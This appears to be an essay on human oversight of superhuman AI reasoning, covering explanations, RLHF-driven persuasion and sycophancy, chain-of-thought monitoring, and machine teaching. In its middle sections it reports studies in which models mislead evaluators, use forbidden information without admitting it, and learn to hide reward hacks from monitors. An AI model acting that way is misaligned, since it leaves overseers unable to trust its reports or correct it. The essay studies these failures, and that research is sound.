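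In that situation, accepting the advice is sensible. Fok and Weld argue that people should rely on an AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case. But they add that if explanations work by producing blind trust in a superhuman AI, it is naive to think that the person is providing meaningful oversight. The results would be the same without the person, or perhaps better.

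The maze calculation shows why people may check better models less. If the AI were wrong one time in 50 instead of one time in five, the average loss in the hard maze would be only 0.2 minutes from accepting its advice, compared with 0.6 minutes from checking the highlighted path. The half-minute check would no longer be worthwhile unless a wrong answer meant losing more than 30 minutes.

An overseer of superhuman reasoning may face very large losses from a mistake, which should make checking worthwhile even if mistakes are rare. But she can't solve the problem alone, so if the answer fails a check, she has to do without it. If she can't carry out the check at all, higher stakes won't make her a better judge and will only give her more reason to refuse advice that might be right.

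The remedies have the same limit. Deciding first helped people find carbohydrates in a photograph because they knew something about food. Honest expressions of doubt helped people recognise shaky answers, but not replace them. Sources help if the answer is already in print, which a new result isn't. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can detect them. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The minister with the forty-year pension plan would be in that position if she had to approve it with only a clear, well-written explanation to go on.

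## What changes when training rewards convincing explanations?

MYCIN generated its explanations from templates. A programmer could rewrite the templates, but the program did not learn from physicians' reactions to its explanations. An expert system's explanation could still lead someone to make a bad decision, but nothing had tuned it to do so.

Developers often tune language models in a way that rewards convincing explanations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If the answers include explanations, the ratings depend on those too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers want correct answers, but training increases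 the human approval that the reward model predicts.

### What persuasion is worth

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters approve every right answer, no matter how the model argues for it. They approve 20 per cent of the wrong answers if the model argues plainly, and 60 per cent if it argues persuasively.

| | Plain arguments | Persuasive arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 60) | 60 | 60 |
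| Wrong answers approved (of 40) | 8 | 24 |
| All answers approved (of 100) | 68 | 84 |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 12% | 29% |

Persuasive arguments raise the number of approved answers from 68 to 84, although the model gets no more questions right. To reach 84 with plain arguments, it would have to get 80 questions right, since raters would then approve those 80 answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. If learning to argue persuasively is easier than learning 20 more answers, training will probably produce more persuasive arguments. The model then has less to gain from learning the answers, because correcting a wrong one adds only 0.4 approvals on average, compared with 0.8 when it argues plainly.

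Rewarding convincing explanations can make a model more persuasive even if it has no intent to mislead. Suppose a model argues persuasively in 50 of its 100 answers, chosen at random. Raters approve 42 of the persuasive answers and 34 of the plain ones, so persuasive answers make up 55 per cent of those approved. Training on approval will then raise their share above half. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, similarly increases if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers.

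*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Using models as raters may not help much, because Kim and Khashabi (2025), whose work the same paper reviews, found that detailed reasoning made models easier to sway even when its conclusion was wrong. In a comparison of 17 models, alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, but larger scale and training for reasoning strengthened resistance to it.

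### An early experiment and its bugs

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's answers. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and generated an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

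For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about similar passages and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only a few simple tests.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Mistaken judgements, before and after RLHF |
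|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

Before RLHF, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Contradictions had helped some of Theta's users catch mistakes, so this training removed one of the few warnings a reader might have had. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote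 but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, against 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed.

But the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to bugs. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 482. The model usually could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

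They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason in writing before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, but they tested only the general reward and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. When they removed the text but kept the newer model and the written reasoning, accuracy was much lower, yet it still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. In the programming task, the code had cut short about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

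Wen and his colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either.

That is a fair description of many overseers, but the problem with the figures for the passages remains. A model that can't see the evidence can't get many more answers right, so persuasion is almost the only way for it to earn more reward. In superhuman reasoning, the model would have evidence that the overseer lacked, and neither experiment tested that situation. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

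### Leaving out what the raters dislike

Training for approval can also distort a model's account of how it reached an answer, even when the answer is right. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a model algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, but told it not to use them. The reward model received only the text of each response. It gave right answers high scores, but lowered them if the explanation mentioned using the book.

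To test whether the model had used the book, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem. Accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions changed by only 1.6 points. So even before any further training, the model used the book but seldom mentioned it in its explanations.

The researchers then generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Much of the gain did not depend on the solution, since accuracy also rose on the versions without it. Training the model on the reward model's preferences had a worse effect. Ferreira and colleagues made eight comparisons, half of them on a second task in which the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about occupations.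 In seven of the eight, the model came to depend more on the forbidden information without a matching increase in admissions.

To fix this, they ran each question again without the forbidden information and told the reward model whether the answer had changed. This reduced the number of misleading explanations. The comparison gives the reward model some evidence about the program's reasoning that doesn't come from the explanation, though less than MYCIN's engineers had. But it works only if the developers already know what to remove from the question.

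### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

Christiano and his colleagues described a more general form of the problem in 2021, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short introduction to it, gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show. Developers use its predictions to search for actions that lead to good results. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looked fine whatever was happening. The model may have predicted the tampering, since it needs that information to predict the picture. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering.

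*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes between two things that training might produce. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises it, a direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they have.

Suppose developers train the model on 1,000 questions about whether the cameras can be trusted. People supplied the answers, and they got 50 wrong because of misleading camera footage. A direct translator whose answers are all correct matches 950 of the supplied answers, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, so the reward favours the simulator. If the developers could find and remove the 50 mistakes, both would match all 950 remaining answers and earn the same reward. Which one the developers got would then depend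 on something else, such as which was easier to learn.

Cleaning up the data therefore produces a tie at best. To break it, developers need questions on which the truth differs from what an ordinary rater would believe, and they need to know the truth. If the reasoning is within human reach, they can get such questions by giving an expert more time or better instruments, as when a second surveyor opens up the damp wall. As the model's reasoning goes further beyond its overseers, even the best expert would be wrong or have no opinion on more of the questions that matter. For those questions, developers have to use a model trained on questions that people can answer.

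For the minister with the forty-year pension plan, a direct translator and a human simulator would give the same verdicts on old plans whose results are known. If the new plan has a flaw that only the model can detect, the translator would report it, while the simulator would tell her what her economists already believe. Both reports could come with a clear explanation, but she would probably find the simulator's easier to accept.

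*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that models have knowledge to elicit. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. The paper proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, indicating the quality each time, and then asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This is meant to make the model extrapolate beyond the best evaluator in its training, but it might extrapolate to the truth or only to what a somewhat cleverer person would believe. Developers could partly test this by leaving their best evaluators out of training and checking the model's answers against those evaluators' judgments.

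A model may also lack the knowledge that an explanation should convey. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly. It did little better than chance on the wrong programs that their own model wrote after RLHF. The model may have had no internal sign that these programs were wrong, in which case even a perfect translator of its internal activity would have found no knowledge of the errors to report.

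### A penalty that reached the reasoning

An obvious response to bad behaviour in a chain of thought is to penalise it. Google did this by accident in one training run, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

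Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the training run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. An overseer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would therefore have reported a great improvement. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent at the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, 100 hacks with 11 unmentioned would have become 126 hacks with 46 unmentioned.

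The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. But in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty teaches the model to change the text that overseers need to notice the hacks.

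*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) tested what happens on programming, mathematics and formal proofs when training rewards a model both for succeeding at the task and for satisfying a monitor that reads its reasoning. The model took longer to learn to hack, but it also learned to hide its hacks, and the monitor became less accurate on all three tasks. On mathematics and proofs, the monitor's accuracy also fell sharply when training rewarded only task success. Keeping the monitor's approval out of the reward is therefore sensible, but it may not keep the reasoning informative.

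Comparing two runs is a fairly crude way to find out which part of training caused a change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to separate the effect of a penalty like Google's from the effects of everything else in training.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can judge

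Rewarding explanations for how readers respond to them can still help. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a way to do this that improved legibility, which they define as how clear and easy to check a solution is.

A model was first trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded only for right final answers. It became very good at the problems, but it started solving each one in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Because clarity did not affect the reward, the solutions could become obscure even though nobody had rewarded obscurity.

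The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were right. The larger model, the prover, played two roles. In its helpful role, training rewarded it for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, training rewarded it for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
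2. The prover learns to convince this verifier in both roles.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, go into the next round's examples.

This differs from training on approval because the helpful prover gets no reward for making a wrong answer convincing. In the example with 100 questions, a reward that counted only approved right answers would be 60 whether the arguments were plain or persuasive. The sneaky role also gives the verifier practice with arguments that would otherwise mislead it.

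Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small verifier had taken part in the training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and many more of them were right. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In a pilot study that they say may have been flawed, they also found that the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and that people caught fewer of them.

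The method worked similarly with verifiers trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check solutions at all, though they could not rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the failure. The result is a reason to doubt that all reasoning, however advanced, can be made clear to every reader.

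The researchers also had the correct answer to every training problem, and their contractors could have solved the problems themselves with more time. For superhuman reasoning, developers would have to train on problems with known answers and hope that the explanations stayed clear on problems without them. It is encouraging that clarity to a small model carried over to human readers, but both judged the same kind of problem.

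Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid the legibility tax by having the model write its chain of thought separately from its proof that the answer is right. Wick and Thompson separated the line of explanation from the line of reasoning for much the same purpose. Kirchner and colleagues' version has a better safeguard, because its verifier has practised on arguments designed to fool it. But the proof still doesn't show how the model found the answer, so an overseer worried about hidden shortcuts would also need to read the chain of thought.

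Later work has tried to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* replaced the reward for satisfying a monitor with a reward for reasoning that carries information about the model's output. The new reward needed no labels showing which solutions were hacks. On the programming and mathematics tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did with a reference reward that used those labels. On the formal proofs, it stayed accurate during training.

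*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changed how training affects the link between the reasoning and the answer. In one task, a model repaired faulty programs and was rewarded based only on tests it could see. It could fix the program or write a lookup table of the expected results, but the lookup table would fail the hidden tests. With the changes, the model still learned to use lookup tables, but its reasoning mentioned the trick far more often. Google's penalty, by contrast, reduced such mentions without reducing the hacks. A developer who sees the trick mentioned can throw out the program and write a better test.

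## Can a machine teach people what only it knows?

The contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' study could judge the prover's solutions because they already knew school mathematics. A clear layout helps an overseer less when she lacks the knowledge behind an answer, but she could try to learn that knowledge from the machine. If that works, she can follow more of the machine's reasoning.

Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research, worked on this problem in the expert system period. MYCIN's builders had taken their rules from physicians, but Michie was interested in knowledge that computers had derived themselves. There were good examples in chess.

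### The human window

In an endgame with a king and rook against a lone king, the three pieces can be arranged in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, not all of them legal. A computer can work backwards from every checkmate and store the best move for each position in a table. A program using this table can play perfectly, but the table contains no reasons for the moves. If a player wonders why the rook should go to a particular square, the table shows only how many moves are left until mate.

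A player couldn't memorise such a table. The rules of chess are easy to memorise and determine every entry, but working out a move from them alone can mean looking 16 moves ahead. Chess teachers offer something in between, which a beginner can remember and carry out during a game. They tell beginners to use the rook to shut the enemy king into a smaller and smaller part of the board, and to bring up their own king to help.

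*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) traces the general idea to Michie's 1982 account of a "human window" of comprehension, set by the brain's limits on storage and computation. The endgame table and the bare rules both fall outside this window, because people can't store the whole table or do all the calculation the rules require. Danny Kopec also examined chess advice of this kind in 1982. He described disasters involving machine assistance that operators could not follow, including the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

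Writing knowledge down as rules doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, here about board features that the researchers had carefully chosen. The trees contained so much that chess experts still had difficulty understanding them. A later program limited each of its definitions to about seven clauses, a figure borrowed from a theory of short-term memory.

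### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learners

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three standards that Michie proposed for learning programs in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone.

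Suppose a program learns to diagnose damp walls from 500 records. It is a weak learner if its diagnoses improve as it sees more records, and a strong one if it can also print its rules. It is ultra-strong if apprentice surveyors who read those rules then diagnose new walls better than apprentices who studied only the records.

A "weak" learner may be the best chess player in the world, because the term doesn't describe how well it performs. Muggleton and colleagues thought most modern machine learning met only the weak standard.

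To measure the ultra-strong standard, Ai and colleagues take the average score on new problems of people who received the machine's rules as an explanation, and subtract the average score of similar people who studied only the examples. If the first group scores 75 per cent and the second 60 per cent, the effect is +15 points. If the first group scores 50 per cent instead, the effect is −10 points, and the explanation is harmful.

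This test measures whether an explanation teaches, not whether it accurately describes the machine's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. But a child who had never seen that method could have learned addition from the description, so it would count as a success by the subtraction alone.

A good score also doesn't show which ability the pupil has gained. She may be able to follow the machine's reasoning when someone sets it out, use its idea on new problems, or tell when the machine is wrong. Michie's standard requires her to use the idea on new problems, but an overseer most needs to tell when the machine is wrong.

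### Grandparents disguised as chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they call the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They used inductive logic programming, a method in which a program works out logical rules from examples. The researchers disguised the family relation "grandparent" as invented chemistry so that pupils couldn't rely on what they already knew. The pupils had to work out which pairs of substances gave an exothermic reaction. The answer depended on whether a third substance linked the two, as a parent links a child to a grandparent.

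The pupils were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and programming. The researchers asked 22 of them to find the rule from examples. Thirteen tried to write one. Only one got it right, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 of seven test questions correctly. After reading the rules that the program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24 on a second test. Students in the other group, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

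The gain is large, but the starting score is oddly low. Five of the seven questions only asked whether a relation held, so random guessing would have got 2.5 of those right on average. Many students may have declined to guess at first, so part of the gain may have come from a greater willingness to answer.

The experiment shows that people can follow a rule they could not find themselves and apply it to more cases of the same kind, so some ideas are hard to discover but easy to understand. But the program's explanation was just the answer to the puzzle, in four short rules, and the researchers already knew it because they had designed the puzzle. Nobody tested whether the students would have noticed a mistake in the rules.

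An earlier experiment in the same paper is relevant to ideas that people have no word for. Seventy-eight students read short logic programs that defined family relations using meaningless or familiar labels, then answered seven questions about each. For "grandparent", the 50 students who could name the relation averaged 6.56, and the 23 who named it wrongly averaged 5.04. For "ancestor", which is defined in terms of itself, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08.

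Recognising a familiar idea may have helped the students answer, or understanding the program may have helped them name it. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and asking students to think of a name first did not improve their answers. Some programs included an extra concept, equivalent to "parent", that made the definition shorter. It cut the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but even there it helped students only under the hardest conditions, and the result was only marginally significant. A concept that a learning program invents to shorten its rules may therefore do very little to help people understand them.

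### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations could do harm as well as good. Their pupils played the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. In earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well.

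A program learned a winning strategy, and the researchers translated it into text and pictures. Players first chose moves in 15 positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. They then trained on nine examples, with or without explanations, and chose moves in 15 more positions. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each condition, whose scores on the first 15 positions were neither very high nor very low.

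The explanations made no difference for wins in one move. For wins in two moves, people who received the explanations did significantly better than those who did not. For wins in three moves, the people who received them did significantly worse than they had before reading them.

The strategies differ greatly in length. To win in two, a player makes a move that leaves her with two pairs and her opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. The opponent can block only one pair. To win in three, she has to create exactly one pair, foresee a reply that leaves her with none, and check that she can then win in two. The full strategy for winning in three takes seven clauses.

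Ai and colleagues explain the results with two limits, which together form their version of the human window. One is a limit on learning, which they model as a pupil's search through all the rules that could be meant. They calculate the number of possible programs with *n* clauses as *m*ⁿ × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*), where *m* is the number of rule patterns, *p* the number of basic concepts and *j* the largest number of conditions in a clause. In this game *m* is 4 and *p* and *j* are both 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million and seven about 34 billion. Judging by people's written accounts of their moves, the online players could manage about two clauses, and a small group of university students about four.

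The other limit is that an explanation helps only if following it takes less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules. Explaining a win in one move doesn't help, for example, because finding the winning move is already easy.

The limits fit the results, but the researchers used the same experiment to estimate how many clauses people could handle. The experiment also had only three kinds of position, so many other theories would fit too. The researchers call their results preliminary and the game a narrow domain. Still, the finding of harm is evidence that a true explanation can be worse than useless. The seven clauses were correct, but people apparently learned only part of the strategy, and that part alone was worse than their own ideas.

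Researchers should test the three abilities separately, because people may be able to use an idea without being able to state it. In the game, only 2 of 37 written accounts from online players who had seen explanations described the two-move strategy well, even though the explanations improved play in those positions.

One way around the limit is to teach in smaller steps. In a later study of the same kind, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a sequence of explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order.

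### Longer explanations and no improvement

In the chemistry experiment, the students read the program's rules directly. For the Island Game and merge sort, people had to write templates that turned the rules into readable text, and each new topic needed new templates. Language models could remove that work. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether model-written explanations would teach people a strategy for finding faults.

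The pupils saw an electrical circuit with exactly one faulty gate and chose which test to run first. A good test divides the suspects as evenly as possible, because either result rules out about half of them. The researchers scored each choice by its expected information. If *p* is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the score is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, two and six scores 0.81, and one and seven scores 0.54. The researchers then adjusted the scores so that the best available test always earned 1.

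A logic program learned the strategy from five circuits. Two language models trained on computer code described what the program did, and other models turned those descriptions into explanations. A panel of models rated these explanations higher than the handwritten templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments.

The grades were already unreliable before any pupil saw the explanations. For the part of the strategy that divides the suspects into two groups, several high-scoring explanations made the critical mistake of ignoring the circuit's structure, so the researchers had to read the best-rated ones themselves and pick a correct one.

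They then analysed the results of 144 people. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. After training on circuits, everyone answered five questions on circuits, five on finding a blockage in a network of water pipes, and five on finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three. This tested whether people could apply an idea to new problems more strictly than the chemistry puzzle did, because two-thirds of the questions were on subjects the training had not covered.

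The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three subjects. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. On circuits, those given the experts' explanations did better than those who had studied only the examples, by about one standard deviation, and also better than those given the models' explanations. The models' explanations still gave no advantage over the examples alone. But the researchers made this comparison after the planned analysis had found no significant difference, and the benefit of the experts' explanations appeared in the other two subjects only when the researchers divided people further by reading time. A new trial would have to confirm this benefit.

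Ai and colleagues blame the length of the models' explanations. The experts stated the central rule briefly, while the models' explanations were well organised but wordy, and reading them may have taken more effort than the problem itself. The graders were told to reward qualities including depth, creativity and level of detail, and to penalise technical language, but they weren't asked to consider whether a person could hold the whole explanation in mind. Developers who train models on such grades would be rewarding qualities that didn't help anyone learn.

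The models in this trial date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better lessons. But the warning about grades doesn't depend on how well the models wrote, because only the trial with people showed that the preferred explanations produced no measurable learning.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The machines discussed so far taught ideas that somebody already knew. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. That makes it a better source of knowledge that no person has.

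Some of that knowledge may be hard to express in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. This suggests that a list of familiar concepts would miss much of what makes the network strong, though it doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain new ideas.

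In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts without specifying them in advance. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had explored and rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the chosen line.

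The method represents a concept as a list of numbers, **v**, and the network's activity after move *t* as another list, **z**ₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, **v** · **z**ₜ, for how strongly the concept is present. The method finds the **v** with the smallest sum of absolute values for which the preferred line (+) scores at least as high as a rejected one (−) at every step: **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻. Keeping that sum small favours a **v** with few non-zero entries, which leaves out irrelevant activity. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, the method reverses the inequality.

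This produced many candidates, so the researchers first filtered out concepts that could not be taught. As the pupil, they chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. The pupil trained on some of those positions and was then tested on others. It learned much more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

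The researchers then checked for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty check measures what grandmasters have played, which is not quite the same as what they know.

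The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
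| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, a rise from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster played a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 first, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, mattered several moves later, when AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice worked only because the pawn on h6 had weakened the black king, and White would have been lost with the pawn still on h7. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

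Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is hard to claim more with four players. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange moves, although players at this level always look for them. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to test these explanations. The researchers made that comparison with an earlier version of AlphaZero but not with people.

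The study doesn't quite meet Michie's standard, which compares an explanation with the data alone, because the examples were the whole lesson and the machine's contribution was to choose them. The study measured whether players could use an idea on new problems, and their comments gave some evidence that they could follow it. One player explained in detail how a quiet queen move prepared a later pawn advance that was "not natural". The researchers' description of the concept behind the bishop move is much vaguer, and they admit that it may not capture the concept. World champions can learn from such examples because they already know so much chess. A club player who saw the same 12 puzzles would probably have remembered the unusual moves without learning the ideas behind them.

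### A proof that experts could take further

In mathematics, a machine can give the whole argument for its answer. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that Claude discovered. One of the problems it speeds up is 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The method that students learn takes about *n*² steps, and decades of research had improved on it only slightly. Many researchers had come to assume that nothing much better existed, and built a theory on that assumption. The new algorithm takes about *n*^1.9992 steps.

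Nobody will use the new method to save time. Even if each step took equally long, *n* would have to reach 2^1250 before the method halved the work. Its value is in the idea, so it matters a good deal whether people can understand that idea.

They can, at least if they are specialists. Imagine two groups of *N* people. Each person has a list of interests drawn from *D* possibilities, and somebody wants to count the interests shared by certain pairs across the groups. Counting one pair at a time is slow. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method counts for every pair at once, but just writing down the answers takes at least *N*² steps. The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips operations needed only for unwanted pairs. Researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and a well-known problem about shortest routes into problems of this kind.

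Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Pruning operations in this way would not work well for most known methods of multiplying matrices. It works here because Coppersmith's method rests on a 1981 identity by Arnold Schönhage that has a suitably sparse structure. So the two researchers were close to ideal pupils, because they already knew the tools and the obstacle, and the part they lacked was fairly small.

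After Claude found the algorithm, they worked to understand it, simplify it, strengthen it and extend it to other problems. Strengthening and extending the result is good evidence that they could use the idea, and better evidence than their saying they understood it. A second paper from the same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), gives a simpler proof. But this is one case, described by the people who did the work, with no comparison group and no test. It also took two leading researchers in exactly the right field. Everyone else can now learn the idea from a paper written for human readers, which is probably how most machine discoveries would have to spread.

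We can't tell from this case how often this will happen. An AI proof that uses tools from the early 1980s and whose central idea fits into a few sentences is inside the human window for experts. A proof with hundreds of unfamiliar cases and no such idea would be more like the endgame table. A computer could check every line, but mathematicians might still find nothing in it to teach their students.

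### Knowing when the teacher is wrong

None of these studies measured whether people could tell when the machine was wrong. In each experiment, the machine's answers were scored as correct. The chemistry rules were correct by design, the strategies for the Island Game and the circuits were sound, and a chess puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. A participant who had only learned to copy the machine would have scored as well as one who could also catch its mistakes. Claude's algorithm was correct too, so the experts' response to it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a subtle error in an incorrect one.

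Schut and colleagues' materials would allow a better test. They had two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths, so they could teach grandmasters from the weaker one and then show them the moves it chose in new positions, including some for which the stronger version had found a clear refutation. Grandmasters who had only come to admire the program might accept all of its moves, but those who understood its ideas should reject more of the bad moves than they did before the lesson, without rejecting more of the good ones.

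Teaching could help with this if it includes the reasons for a rule, as in Clancey's tetracycline example. A player who knows that the queen sacrifice depends on the pawn at h6, and not just that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice its queen, can reject the sacrifice when the pawn is missing.
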